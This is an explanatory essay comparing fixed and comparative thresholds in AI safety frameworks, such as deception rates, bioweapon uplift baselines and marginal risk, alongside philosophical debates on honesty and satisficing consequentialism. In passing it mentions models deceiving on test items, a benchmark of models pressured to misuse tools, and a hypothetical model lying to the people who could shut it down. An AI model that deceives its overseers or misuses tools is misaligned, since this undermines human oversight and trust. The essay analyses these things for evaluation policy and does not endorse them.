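# Absolute and comparative thresholds for honesty, dangerous capability and other AI traits

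## What a threshold does and the ways to fix one

A safety threshold for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the point on a scale at which a verdict about the system changes, for example from acceptable to unacceptable. The scale may measure how often the system deceives people, or how much it helps a novice trying to build a weapon. An absolute threshold is set at a fixed level, whatever the alternatives are. A comparative threshold is set at some distance from a baseline, or at some ratio to it. The baseline may be an earlier model, a rival's model, a group of humans or the tools people had in some past year. Companies that build the most advanced systems use both kinds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which test results trigger which safeguards. Philosophers have argued over a similar choice for much longer, mostly about virtues such as honesty and about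 what makes an act right.

### From degrees to a verdict

Honesty comes in degrees. A language model, a program that writes text in reply to what people type, may deceive on 3% of the items in a test or on 30%. But the decision to release the model is yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer gets from a measurement to that decision. The developer compares its estimate of the risk with criteria it chose beforehand. If the risk is acceptable, the release can go ahead. If not, the developer adds safeguards and reassesses the system, repeating this until the risk is acceptable. The criteria include the threshold, which the developer needs in order to act on its estimate.

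A developer can make a threshold less abrupt by releasing a model to a few vetted customers before the public gets it. Safety engineers in older industries often use three bands instead of a single cutoff: risk that nobody can justify, risk that the operator must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and risk low enough to leave alone. But the borders between these bands are still thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, which makes the cutoff more cautious but doesn't remove it. The margin covers errors in testing and later gains in capability.

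A threshold also lets a developer decide in advance how it will respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an "if-then" structure in which certain safeguards follow if a model reaches a certain capability. This is meant to keep developers from paying for safeguards years too early or starting on them after the danger has arrived.

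The threshold problem is the difficulty of justifying one place for a cutoff on a scale that has no natural break. Suppose a developer decides that a model may deceive on at most 10% of test items. The developer needs a reason for choosing 10% rather than 9% or 11%, and the fact that 10 is a round number is a weak reason.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) states the problem most clearly, though its subject is moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and many theories grant that status to any being with enough of some property, such as cognitive ability. Some degree x must then be enough while a slightly lower degree, x − 1, is not, and it is hard to see how such a small difference could justify such a large change in standing. The paper also separates two complaints that people often confuse. A threshold is arbitrary if nobody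 has a sufficient reason for placing it at x and not elsewhere. It is vague if, over some range of degrees, there is no fact about which side a being falls on, so that even knowing everything about the being would not settle the question. Vagueness calls for caution within that range, whereas arbitrariness is a fault in the theory that supplied the threshold. A 10% limit on deception is too precise to be vague, but it may still be arbitrary.

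### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Deception and weapon-building are different kinds of trait. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), philosophers of machine learning say that a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A disposition, which AI researchers usually call a propensity, is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) illustrate the difference with a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so, and therefore has the dangerous capability without the disposition.

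The gap also misleads in the other direction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, so it is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A tester who looked only at its score could mistake restraint for a lack of skill. In the paper's experiments, systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in ways that could be predicted from traits such as risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects beyond one's knowledge.

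Models also don't become better disposed just by becoming more capable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models under pressure to use tools they should leave alone, found general capability "largely decoupled" from the tendency to behave safely. A developer that wants assurance on both therefore needs a threshold for each. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model for writing code, treats honesty as a propensity and counts any output that contradicts what the model has learned as a lapse. It reports scores on tests of dangerous knowledge under a separate heading.

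Some traits need two cutoffs. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places traits on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each test item a lower and an upper bound. Two bounds suit a trait like risk aversion, since an investment adviser can be too timid or too bold, but deception needs only an upper limit.

### One model against four standards

The following case is invented. A model deceives on 12% of the items in a test. Its predecessor deceived on 20% of the same items, the best rival model on 9%, and a group of human volunteers on 15%. The developer could apply any of these standards:

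| Standard | Highest rate that passes | Verdict on 12% |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit | 10% | Fail |
| No worse than the predecessor | 20% | Pass |
| No worse than the human group | 15% | Pass |
| No worse than the best rival | 9% | Fail |

Two people who accept every measurement can still disagree about the release because they hold the model to different standards. AI companies make these comparisons themselves. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model among the possible baselines.

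Real results can also look more or less reassuring depending on the baseline. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge. Human experts scored 22.0%, the new model 23.8% (give or take 6.2 points), and gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, 40.7%. The new model therefore scores about the same as a human expert and well below a model that is already available.

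The standards fall into four kinds, which the table above does not fully show. One kind is a fixed level, such as the 10% limit. The strictest standards of this kind are the "red lines" that some campaigners want for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces them to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks are categorically intolerable and should be forbidden rather than managed.

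A comparison with a fixed baseline measures the system against a set date or value. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical danger, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), is an example. It concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

A moving baseline is a point of comparison that changes over time. The European Union's AI Act contains one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models, not a set figure. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also distinguishes fixed from moving baselines for marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a baseline, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they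 mean.

"No worse than the predecessor" can be read in two ways. It could mean no worse than the particular model that deceived on 20% of items, which fixes the baseline, or no worse than whichever model came last, which changes the baseline with each new model. The model that deceives on 12% of items passes under both readings. But if the next model deceives on 14%, it passes against the fixed 20% baseline and fails against the 12% of the model it replaces.

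The remaining kind of standard is a contrastive claim, which is true or false only relative to a set of alternatives, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* explains. It is easy to confuse with a moving baseline. A rule such as "no worse than the best rival" already names its alternative, so the figures are enough to reach a verdict. The claim that the developer ought to release the 12% model names no alternative, so on a contrastive reading even complete figures can't settle it until someone supplies one. If deception is the only consideration, the developer ought to release the model rather than leave users with the predecessor, but it is not true that the developer ought to release it rather than send them to the rival.

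### When a fixed baseline is a fixed level in other words

A comparison with a fixed baseline looks relative, and in one important case it is not. Let s be the system's score, b the baseline's score and x the margin that the rule allows. The rule "no more than x above the baseline" is

s − b ≤ x,

and adding b to both sides gives

s ≤ b + x.

If b is a known constant, so is b + x. "No more than 2 points above the human group's 15%" means "no more than 17%", and the same systems pass under either wording. Similarly, a ratio rule of the form s ≤ k × b sets a fixed level if b is fixed, so "no more than half the predecessor's 20%" is the same as the 10% limit in the table. One can also describe any fixed level as a distance from any constant. The wording of a standard is therefore a poor guide to whether it is absolute or comparative. The standard is comparative if its cutoff would move if somebody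 found a different value for the baseline, and absolute if it would not.

A baseline may still give a reason to look in one part of the scale rather than another, which 17% alone does not. But the margin x needs its own justification, and choosing 2 points rather than 3 raises the same problem as choosing a threshold.

The equivalence depends on b being known and fixed, and often it is neither. In the invented case, a second group of volunteers might deceive on 11% of the items, compared with 15% for the first group. The model's 12% would then fail the human comparison, though the model had not changed. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that the human baselines in AI testing must become more rigorous before comparisons with them mean much. A change in the baseline is most likely to reverse results that are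 close to the threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic ran trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a stated set of other resources. The company had registered a cutoff of 2 times in advance, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 came out at 1.97 times. If the people without the model had scored 2% lower, the same performance with the model would have crossed the cutoff.

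A baseline can have a fixed date and still have an unknown value. We know which tools existed in 2021, but not how far a novice could have got with them towards a biological weapon. Cyberattacks at least have damage figures, although the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, about $500 billion a year worldwide, has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. There have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so the baseline has to come from experts' judgements about how a hypothetical attacker would fare at each stage, which can't be checked against real attacks. If a new panel of experts revises the baseline b, the threshold b + x changes too.

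Threats can also change while b stays fixed. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs $1 million, and a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $20 million, so the model adds $10 million. If the number of attempts then triples for reasons unrelated to AI, the same model, compared with the same tools, adds $30 million. A cutoff on the success rate would give the same result as before, even though a model that passes could now add three times as much harm. Under a $20 million cap on added harm, the model would have passed before but would now fail. The Frontier Model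 Forum raises this problem with standards frozen at a past date, noting that threats evolve, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Who holds which position

*The Demandingness of Virtue* (Siscoe, 2020) holds that "honest" is literally true only of someone at the very top of the scale. The virtue ethicists Christine Swanton and Dan Russell require only a character that is good enough, which for Swanton depends on the circumstances. Among consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, satisficers call an act right if its results are good enough, while scalar consequentialists hold that acts are only better or worse than one another. Contrastivists treat "ought" as relative to a set of alternatives. In AI policy, the backers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want the same verifiable limits for everyone, and Anterola and colleagues argue for a common minimum that any company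 may exceed. Williams and colleagues document that, by October 2025, at least six large developers had written policies that refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models.

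## Honesty as the top of a scale, or as good enough for the circumstances

By Siscoe's standard, none of the models or human volunteers in the invented case is honest, and neither is a model that deceives on one item in a thousand. Siscoe writes about people, but his argument depends on what the word "honest" means, so it should apply to anything people call honest.

The argument starts with the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who is supposed to have walked through Athens in daylight with a lamp, looking for an honest man, because he thought Athenian life corrupted nearly everyone. Some modern virtue ethicists are almost as severe. Julia Annas denies that the Roman Stoics were fully virtuous, because they tolerated slavery. Lisa Tessman thinks unjust people are quite ordinary, because most societies oppress somebody and most of their members take part. The usual objection is that this standard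 is too strict, since we all know people we would call honest, and they live in imperfect societies too.

Christine Swanton and Dan Russell answer the objection by setting a lower threshold. Swanton defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to things "in an excellent or good enough way". Because the world is full of scarcity, conflict and catastrophe, she lets the threshold vary with the circumstances, so a Stoic could be virtuous by doing well enough given the circumstances in Rome. Russell holds that someone who is virtuous enough really is virtuous, though not perfectly. According to STRUCTURE, a trade magazine for structural engineers, he concedes that nobody fully possesses even one virtue. He calls virtue "a vague satis concept", after the Latin for "enough", and draws no definite boundary. Russell and Diogenes could therefore agree about how honest the Athenians were and still disagree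 about whether to call them honest.

### Long roads and straight roads

Siscoe thinks that threshold accounts get the word "honest" wrong. His evidence comes from linguistics, where many researchers divide gradable adjectives (those that allow comparisons, such as "longer" or "more honest") into two classes. "Long" is a relative adjective, and its threshold shifts with the context. Hair that counts as long on an infant would be short on an adult. "Straight" is an absolute adjective, and its threshold stays at one end of the scale. A straight line has no bend at all, in any context. Absolute adjectives often come in pairs, such as "straight" and "bent" or "closed" and "open", where the first applies only at the very top of the scale and the second applies at the slightest departure from it.

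People seem to make this distinction from an early age. Syrett (2007), in *Learning about the Structure of Scales*, found that children as young as three treat "big", "full" and "spotted" differently when they decide whether the word applies. "Big" is relative, "full" requires a maximum, and "spotted" requires only a minimum.

"Absolute" has a narrower meaning here than in "absolute threshold", which also covers cutoffs partway along the scale, such as a 10% limit on deception. Siscoe accepts that a word could in principle have a fixed cutoff partway along, but he sets the possibility aside because linguists don't treat it as a serious account of how adjectives work. He therefore argues against thresholds that move with the context, as Swanton's does. His only objection to a fixed 10% limit would be that a model which passes isn't literally honest.

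Siscoe tells the two classes apart mainly by what sounds right to a competent speaker. If two pipes are on a table and one is clearly longer, "point to the long one" is a sensible request even if neither is especially long, because the listener adjusts the threshold to fall between them. With two bent sticks, "point to the straight one" doesn't work even if one is clearly straighter. It becomes sensible only when one of the sticks is perfectly straight. However, "the long one" also fails for two roads of seven and eight thousand miles. Siscoe replies that "long" can separate things in the middle of its scale but not at the extremes, whereas "straight" can separate them at the extremes but not in the middle.

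The sorites, an ancient puzzle about small steps, gives another test. Taking one centimetre off a long thing never seems to stop it being long, and by repeating the step one can "prove" that nothing is long. The matching claim about "straight" is false, because removing the last degree of bend from a stick makes it straight. Finally, English speakers can call a pipe "completely straight", meaning that nobody can straighten it further, but not "completely long".

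### Two liars and a spy

Suppose Mark has told four white lies this week and Susan two. Susan is more honest, but Siscoe finds "point to the honest person" a bad request. If Susan has told no lies and Mark two, the request is fine. "Honest" thus behaves like "straight", in that it can single out one of a pair only if that one is at the top of the scale.

The sorites gives the same result. Its premise would be that telling one fewer lie never makes a dishonest person honest, which is false when someone goes from one lie to none. Siscoe notes that counting lies is too crude, because a habitual liar who has had no opportunity to lie this week is still dishonest, so he restates the premise in terms of dispositions. It is still false, because someone who would lie in exactly one situation becomes honest when that tendency is removed. "Completely honest" also sounds natural, as it should if honesty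 has a maximum.

His remaining evidence comes from hiring. A manager who learns that an applicant lied several times on a form can reject the applicant by saying "we need someone who is honest". An intelligence agency can use the same words to reject a would-be spy who told no lies but left out a previous marriage. The agency applies a far stricter standard without redefining "honest".

Siscoe explains this by separating imprecision from vagueness. "Ten inches" has an exact meaning, but people often use it loosely, and nobody objects if a nine-inch stick passes as ten inches. A contractor can still insist on the exact meaning by saying that the board needs to be ten inches and this one is only nine. "Long" can't be made precise in this way. If a foreman needs a girder over a hundred feet long and is offered a ninety-foot one, saying that he needs a long one doesn't convey the length he requires.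 Since the agency can make "honest" more precise just by using it in a demanding setting, Siscoe infers that the word's core meaning is an exact point, perfect honesty.

Siscoe accepts that when we call parents, teachers or friends honest, we say something useful but false. The same is true of calling people "just", and perhaps "virtuous". On his view, Diogenes was right that the Athenians were not honest. Siscoe thinks a theory of virtue need not match how people loosely use these words.

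Siscoe doesn't extend the conclusion to every virtue. "Completely generous" and "completely courageous" sound odd, which suggests that generosity and courage may have no maximum. But another test suggests that "courageous" is an absolute adjective. If Mark hides in his foxhole while Susan leaves the trench but loses her nerve at the gates of the enemy fortress, it is odd to ask for "the person whose war effort was courageous". The request would have been fine if she had gone on. Siscoe leaves the question open and admits that a mixture of absolute and relative virtues would cause trouble for "virtuous". Two people might be perfectly honest and just, and both count as generous, though one is more generous than the other. If "virtuous" is absolute, the more generous person would not be more virtuous, which is a surprising result.

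### How far the tests can be trusted

Siscoe relies on his own judgements about what sounds right and reports no survey of speakers. Some of these judgements seem open to doubt. The request for "the honest person" might fail because two white lies and four are too close for either Susan or Mark to stand out. Siscoe's example about justice has a wider gap. Susan pays one worker $20 and another $15 for the same task, Mark pays $20 and $5, and Siscoe still finds "point to the just person" unacceptable. But suppose Susan has told two white lies and Mark has spent the week defrauding pensioners. It then seems natural to ask which of them is the honest one, and the answer is Susan. Siscoe can reply that the speaker is using "honest" loosely. But if loose use makes the request acceptable here, the request's failure in the original case supports his view less strongly than he needs.

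The linguistic work Siscoe builds on provides another test, which he doesn't apply to "honest". Kennedy and McNally point out in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* that "the floor is drier than the countertop" implies that the countertop is not dry, because nothing can be drier than a completely dry thing. If "honest" also names a maximum, "Susan is more honest than Mark" should imply that Mark is not honest. Yet "they are both honest, but Susan is more honest" doesn't sound like a contradiction.

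Linguists have the same trouble with "clean". Siu observes in *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts* that if "clean" means perfectly clean, as the endpoint account holds, it should be a contradiction to call two towels clean and add that one is cleaner than the other. Yet people say such things without difficulty. The usual defence, which Siu disputes, is that the speaker first uses "clean" loosely, to mean close to perfectly clean. Siscoe would need the same defence for Susan and Mark, so the case for perfect honesty depends on whether it works.

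The linguists Assaf Toledo and Galit Sassoon raise a related objection, which Siscoe discusses. People call a kitchen knife clean after a rinse, but not a surgical instrument. A mark that nobody would notice on a child's shirt makes a tuxedo dirty. If "clean" meant the top of the scale, the kind of object shouldn't matter. *Can a car really run on empty?*, a master's thesis on the dispute, contrasts their explanation with Kennedy's. Kennedy attributes the difference between relative and absolute adjectives to the structure of their scales. Toledo and Sassoon attribute it to the type of comparison class, the set of things or states against which a speaker measures the object, so on their theory even an "absolute" adjective involves a comparison.

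Siscoe answers that imprecision is acceptable whenever it doesn't get in the way of what people are trying to do. A surgeon needs an instrument free of microscopic bacteria, and a cook needs a knife free of visible scraps. Both use "clean" with the same literal meaning, but the cook's purpose tolerates a larger departure from it. Some experimental evidence supports this distinction between what a word means and how loosely people may use it. Leffel, Xiang and Kennedy (2016) argue in *Imprecision is pragmatic*, based on how people process absolute adjectives, that such an adjective means the endpoint of its scale and that a separate "global pragmatic threshold" governs how much deviation from the literal meaning is allowed.

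The reply is a reasonable defence of the claim about meaning. But it keeps the endpoint by adding a second threshold, and anyone deciding whether a particular knife is fit for use must rely on the second threshold.

### "Safe" and "dangerous"

Developers and regulators use "safe" and "dangerous" at least as often as "honest". Kennedy and McNally classify scales by whether they include both endpoints, only one, or neither. They put "safe", along with "certain" and "pure", on a scale that has a top but no bottom. Their evidence is that "the treatment is completely safe" sounds fine and "the treatment is completely dangerous" does not. "Safe" has a maximum because a treatment can be free of all danger, but "dangerous" has none because a more dangerous treatment is always conceivable.

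They also propose that an adjective whose scale has an endpoint will normally take that endpoint as its standard. An endpoint gives speakers a fixed value, which spares them from working out a threshold from the context. If m(x) is the degree to which x is safe, then "x is safe" is true exactly when

m(x) = 1,

so a treatment with any risk at all isn't literally safe.

The standard for "dangerous" is harder to place, but it seems to depend on the context. Perfect safety is zero danger, so the scale of danger has a bottom, and "dangerous" might take the bottom as its standard, as "wet" and "bent" do. Then x would be dangerous whenever m(x) < 1, that is, whenever it fell short of perfect safety. Kennedy and McNally's test for such words casts doubt on this, because "Flying is more dangerous than staying at home" hardly implies that flying is dangerous, whereas "The floor is wetter than the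 countertop" does imply that the floor is wet. They allow exceptions to the endpoint rule, and "dangerous" looks like one. If so, a developer can't tell from the phrase "dangerous capability" where danger starts. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical danger concerns "meaningful" help to novices, and without that qualifier any help at all would count.

"Safe" has a further complication, because something can be unsafe in many ways. Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives*, considers a reading on which a neighbourhood is safe only if it is safe in every respect. Someone who knows that "some big enough danger exists" there can say that it isn't safe, without knowing whether the danger is robbery or something else. On this reading, an AI model that was harmless in biology but dangerous in computer security would not be safe. The number of respects in which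 something must be safe has a natural maximum, which is all of them, but because a danger has to be "big enough" to count, someone still has to decide how much is too much in each respect.

### From a word to a rule

A limit of zero lies has one advantage over a limit such as 10%. Telling no lies differs in kind from telling some, whereas 10% and 11% differ only in degree, so a regulator who picks zero has an answer to the threshold problem. This makes zero attractive for conduct where a single instance is too many. If one lie to the people responsible for shutting a model down could be disastrous, a rule that the model must never lie to them needs no further argument for setting the limit at zero rather than 1%.

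The endpoint standard works badly as a general standard for honesty. Suppose two models each answer ten million questions a day. One lies once in a million answers, or ten times a day, and the other lies every time. Neither meets the standard. Siscoe's account still allows us to say that the first model is far more honest, but the difference doesn't matter under a rule based only on whether a model is honest. If every available model fails, a regulator must either forbid them all or ignore the rule, and a developer who cuts the rate of lying from one in a hundred to one in a million gains nothing under it.

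Siscoe's argument doesn't oblige a regulator to require complete honesty either. Even if he is right about English, a legislature can leave out the word "honest" and require that a model deceive on no more than 1% of the items in a specified test. It would then be permitting models that aren't literally honest. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm the deception would do, how hard it would be to prevent and what people would use instead, not on the meaning of "honest". That meaning matters more for what companies may claim. If Siscoe is right, a company that advertises a model as honest says something false unless the model never deceives, though customers may well understand the claim loosely.

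Once people tolerate some imprecision, they again have to decide where to place a cutoff. The manager and the intelligence agency both said they needed someone honest, and to apply the word, each had to decide which lapses mattered for the job. Similarly, a company might accept one false answer in a thousand from a model that suggests recipes but refuse one in a hundred thousand from a model that advises on drug doses. Siscoe's principle, that imprecision is acceptable when it doesn't interfere with the purpose, explains why the two limits should differ, but not why the recipe model's limit should be one in a thousand rather than one in nine hundred. Kennedy and McNally's example of a theatre that people call "empty" although a few seats are taken raises the same problem. The size of the theatre and the expected attendance affect how many people are too many, but they don't determine an exact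 number.

In practice, Siscoe and Swanton could therefore approve the same models for the same uses. He would say that the recipe model is not honest but is close enough for recipes, and she could say that it is honest by the standard that suits recipes. They differ over the lies that the model still tells. For Siscoe, each one is a failure of honesty that somebody has decided to tolerate, so there is always a reason to reduce the number. On a threshold account, a model that meets the threshold has the virtue of honesty, and a developer could more easily conclude that no work is left to do.

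Threshold accounts also have to specify the cutoff. A vague boundary such as Russell's may be right for judging a person's character, where there is no deadline for a verdict, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which side of the line it is on. "Good enough" also has at least two meanings. It can mean reaching a set level or coming close enough to the best anyone could have done in the circumstances. Under the second meaning, the standard rises whenever something better becomes possible.

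## "Good enough" in consequentialism: a fixed level or closeness to the best

Consequentialists have worked out both meanings of "good enough" in detail because their classical standard, maximizing, is so hard to meet. Under maximizing, an act is permissible only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Joe Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) that this rules out going to the cinema, buying a spare pair of shoes and having a drink at the pub, since the same time or money could do more good elsewhere.

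Michael Slote proposed an alternative, satisficing consequentialism, in a 1984 symposium with Philip Pettit. It counts an act as right if its outcome is good enough, even when the agent could have done better. Slote thought this came closer to common-sense morality. The word "satisficing" comes from economics, where it described a way to save time and other resources when searching. Someone selling a house may take the first decent offer because waiting for a better one uses up time and might not succeed. The seller is still maximizing, once we count the time lost by waiting. Slote went further and thought it could be rational to pick a worse option for no reason at all, as Richard Yetter Chappell explains in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019).

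### Two views and three formulas

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), Thomas Hurka names the two meanings of "good enough" that appear in Slote's writings. Absolute-level satisficing requires an outcome above a fixed threshold of goodness, and comparative satisficing requires one that doesn't fall too far short of the best available.

Suppose the fixed threshold is 80 on a welfare scale and a village stands at 20. If a helper could raise it to 90, both views let the helper stop at 80. If the helper can raise it only to 60, absolute-level satisficing requires the full improvement, as maximizing would, while comparative satisficing requires only a reasonable share of the 40 points. If the village already stands at 85 and the helper could raise it to 100, absolute-level satisficing requires nothing, but comparative satisficing still requires a reasonable share of the 15 points.

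Ben Bradley tests formulas of both kinds in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). Let u be the utility of an act, meaning how good its outcome is, and let b be the utility of the best act available. On the fixed-level formula, an act is right exactly when

u ≥ n or u = b.

The second clause covers situations where nothing the agent can do reaches n. On the percentage formula, an act is right exactly when

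u ≥ p × b,

where p is a fraction such as 0.8. On the distance formula, it is right exactly when

u ≥ b − d.

The percentage and distance formulas resemble the ratio and margin rules for AI models, with the best available act as the baseline. Because b depends on what the agent can do, the baseline moves whenever the options change. With n = 80, p = 0.8 and d = 15, the formulas permit these acts:

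| Utilities of the available acts | Fixed level of 80 | At least 80% of the best | Within 15 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 40 | 100, 90 | 100, 90 | 100, 90 |
| 200, 100, 90, 40 | 200, 100, 90 | 200 | 200 |
| 30, 25 | 30 | 30, 25 | 30, 25 |

All three formulas permit the act worth 90 when the best alternative is worth 100. If an act worth 200 becomes available, the percentage cutoff rises to 160 and the distance cutoff to 185, so only the fixed level still permits the act worth 90, even though the act and its results have not changed. When the options are worth 30 and 25, neither reaches the fixed level of 80, and the fixed-level formula requires the act worth 30. The comparative cutoffs fall to 24 and 15, so both permit the act worth 25.

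Neither kind of rule is stricter in every situation. With these figures, the fixed level is stricter than both comparative formulas if the best act is worth less than 95, and more lenient than both if it is worth more than 100. A regulator who wants the stricter standard therefore needs some idea of how good the best alternative will be before choosing between a fixed limit and a comparative one.

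The two comparative formulas can also give different results. They allow the same gap when the best option is worth 75, because a fifth of 75 is 15. The distance formula is stricter when the best is worth more than that, and the percentage formula is stricter when it is worth less. The percentage formula also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If the options are worth 30 and 20, the cutoff is 24 and the lower option fails. If measuring from a different starting point adds 100 to both values, the options are worth 130 and 120 and the cutoff is 104, so the lower option passes. The distance formula permits the lower option both times, because the gap is still 10.

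Bradley's formulas measure the whole outcome, whereas Hurka's comparative view measures the improvement. If the village stands at 90 and could reach 100, doing nothing secures 90% of the best outcome but none of the available improvement. A percentage rule therefore has to specify whether the percentage is of the best outcome or of the available improvement.

### Snacks, pain and Bach

Hurka thinks the choice between the views depends on the kind of good involved. He contrasts subjective values, such as pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, with objective or "perfectionist" values, such as knowledge, achievement and virtue, which are good for people regardless of how much they want or enjoy them.

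Hurka favours a fixed level for subjective values. In one of Slote's examples, a person who has had a good lunch would enjoy a free chocolate bar that is available nearby. Maximizing makes it wrong not to get the chocolate. Hurka finds that implausible, since he thinks nobody has a duty to make a reasonably contented person more content. He also rejects comparative satisficing here, because it would let you relieve only a reasonable percentage of someone's intense pain even when you could relieve all of it without any sacrifice.

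Hurka's judgement is different for achievement. Someone with the talent of Bach or Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold with little effort, and under absolute-level satisficing would then have no further duty to develop that talent. Hurka thinks the duty applies at least as much to the very talented as to everyone else, even apart from any benefit to others. Comparative satisficing does better because it leaves Bach with something to do, but Hurka prefers maximizing. He sees the same difference in popular slogans. People tell one another to be happy, not as happy as possible, but the goal in the Olympic motto is not to be "reasonably fast". He presents these judgements as the balance of intuition and accepts that any of the rules is logically compatible with any kind of value.

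Hurka counts virtue as an objective value, so his argument suggests that people who care about honesty for its own sake should aim for as much of it as they can get, which is close to Siscoe's ideal. A developer that limits deception only because lies distress or frustrate users has more reason to accept a fixed level. The pain case counts against a percentage rule for that developer, at least when removing the remaining deception would require no sacrifice.

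### Killing Bob

All three formulas have a worse problem, which Bradley calls the "gratuitous prevention of goodness". Suppose an outcome would be worth 100 if you did nothing, but you step in for no reason and reduce it to 90. Since 90 is good enough under all three formulas, they imply that you have done nothing wrong. Jason Rogers's *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010) gives a milder case, in which Smith eats a cookie even though leaving it would have given him the same pleasure and other people more.

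Tim Mulgan had already shown how bad the results could be. In his example, Mary stands on a bridge while a trolley with ten passengers runs out of control towards a cliff. She can stop it by throwing a heavy sandbag onto the tracks or by shooting Bob, an innocent bystander, so that his body falls in front of it. If each life saved counts as 10 and each life taken as −10, the sandbag is worth 100 and shooting Bob is worth 90, so all three formulas permit Mary to shoot him.

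Maximizing consequentialists also face objections about killing, such as the case of the surgeon who secretly kills one person to provide organs for five. But they can at least answer that the killing has the best results. Slater notes that satisficers can't say this about Bob, because the sandbag option was better by their own measure.

Raising the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. A 95% cutoff would protect Bob when there are ten passengers, but with a hundred passengers it would permit shooting him, because that secures 99% of the possible good. Requiring a distance of less than 10 from the best outcome would protect him however many people were on board. But it would also make it wrong to keep any money that could save one more life, which would bring back the heavy demands Slote wanted to avoid. Slater argues more generally that a formula lenient enough to ease the demands of everyday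 life will also permit abhorrent acts.

Bradley found one version that avoids the objection about gratuitous prevention. It takes account of what the agent would have to sacrifice, so the agent always has some reason for doing less than the best. He rejected it because that reason can be too weak. The objection still did lasting damage to the theory, which most philosophers had dismissed for more than twenty years, according to Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* (2020).

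Rogers builds his defence on the version that Bradley rejected. He first limits satisficing to cases where doing the best would require a "comparatively significant" sacrifice from the agent. In the view he goes on to defend, whether an act is permissible also depends on the value of the situation before the act, and on whether an alternative is appreciably better given the effort it takes. Trent may stay on the bench where he is relaxing instead of walking to a stand for a candy bar, because the extra pleasure is small compared with the effort. Mary may not shoot Bob, because throwing the sandbag instead would require little or no sacrifice from her.

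This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but Rogers admits that he has no precise algorithm for deciding which sacrifices are significant. His cutoff is relative to the agent's sacrifice, the other options and the starting point, and he has to set it by intuition. Mulgan also doubts that a theory is still consequentialist if it defines obligations partly by how much the agent must sacrifice to meet them.

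### A ceiling on effort

Chappell thinks satisficers put the threshold on the wrong scale. The complaint against maximizing was that it asks too much of people, so he limits what morality can ask of them and requires them to do as much good as possible within the limit. Let u(A) be the utility of an act A, w(A) the willpower it takes and X a ceiling on the willpower that morality can demand. Then A is permissible exactly when

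u(A) ≥ u(B) for every available act B with w(B) ≤ max(X, w(A)).

The agent may stop at X, but if they put in more effort, they must do the most good possible for that amount of effort. This forbids pointless interference, because leaving events alone usually takes no more willpower than making them worse. It also protects Bob if the gun and the sandbag are equally hard for Mary to use.

Chappell measures burdens in willpower because he thinks two requests can have the same cost but differ in difficulty. A request to give a large part of your savings to charity is hard to meet if you have never considered doing so. It would be easier if you had already set up the donation while sleepwalking, your dreams had got you used to the idea, and you were asked only not to cancel it. The cost is the same in both cases, but Chappell thinks the second request is less demanding because it is easier to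 meet.

Chappell takes the value of X in his formula from a theory of blame. On "quality of will" theories, people deserve blame when their acts show too little moral concern. X is the effort that a particular agent, at a particular time, would have to be willing to make in order to show adequate concern. A selfish person would need to be willing to make more effort, so his ceiling is high. If he becomes kinder and needs only a quarter of the willpower to treat others decently, his ceiling drops to a quarter, though what he has to do for them may stay much the same.

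Chappell's reply to Bradley has the best claim of any to a principled cutoff. He argues that there is a sharp natural difference between blaming someone slightly and not blaming them at all, whereas a scale of utility has no obvious break below the maximum. But moral concern also comes in degrees, and he assumes that a theory of blame can tell us how much concern is adequate. If it can't, the cutoff for adequate concern still needs a justification, just as the cutoff for utility did.

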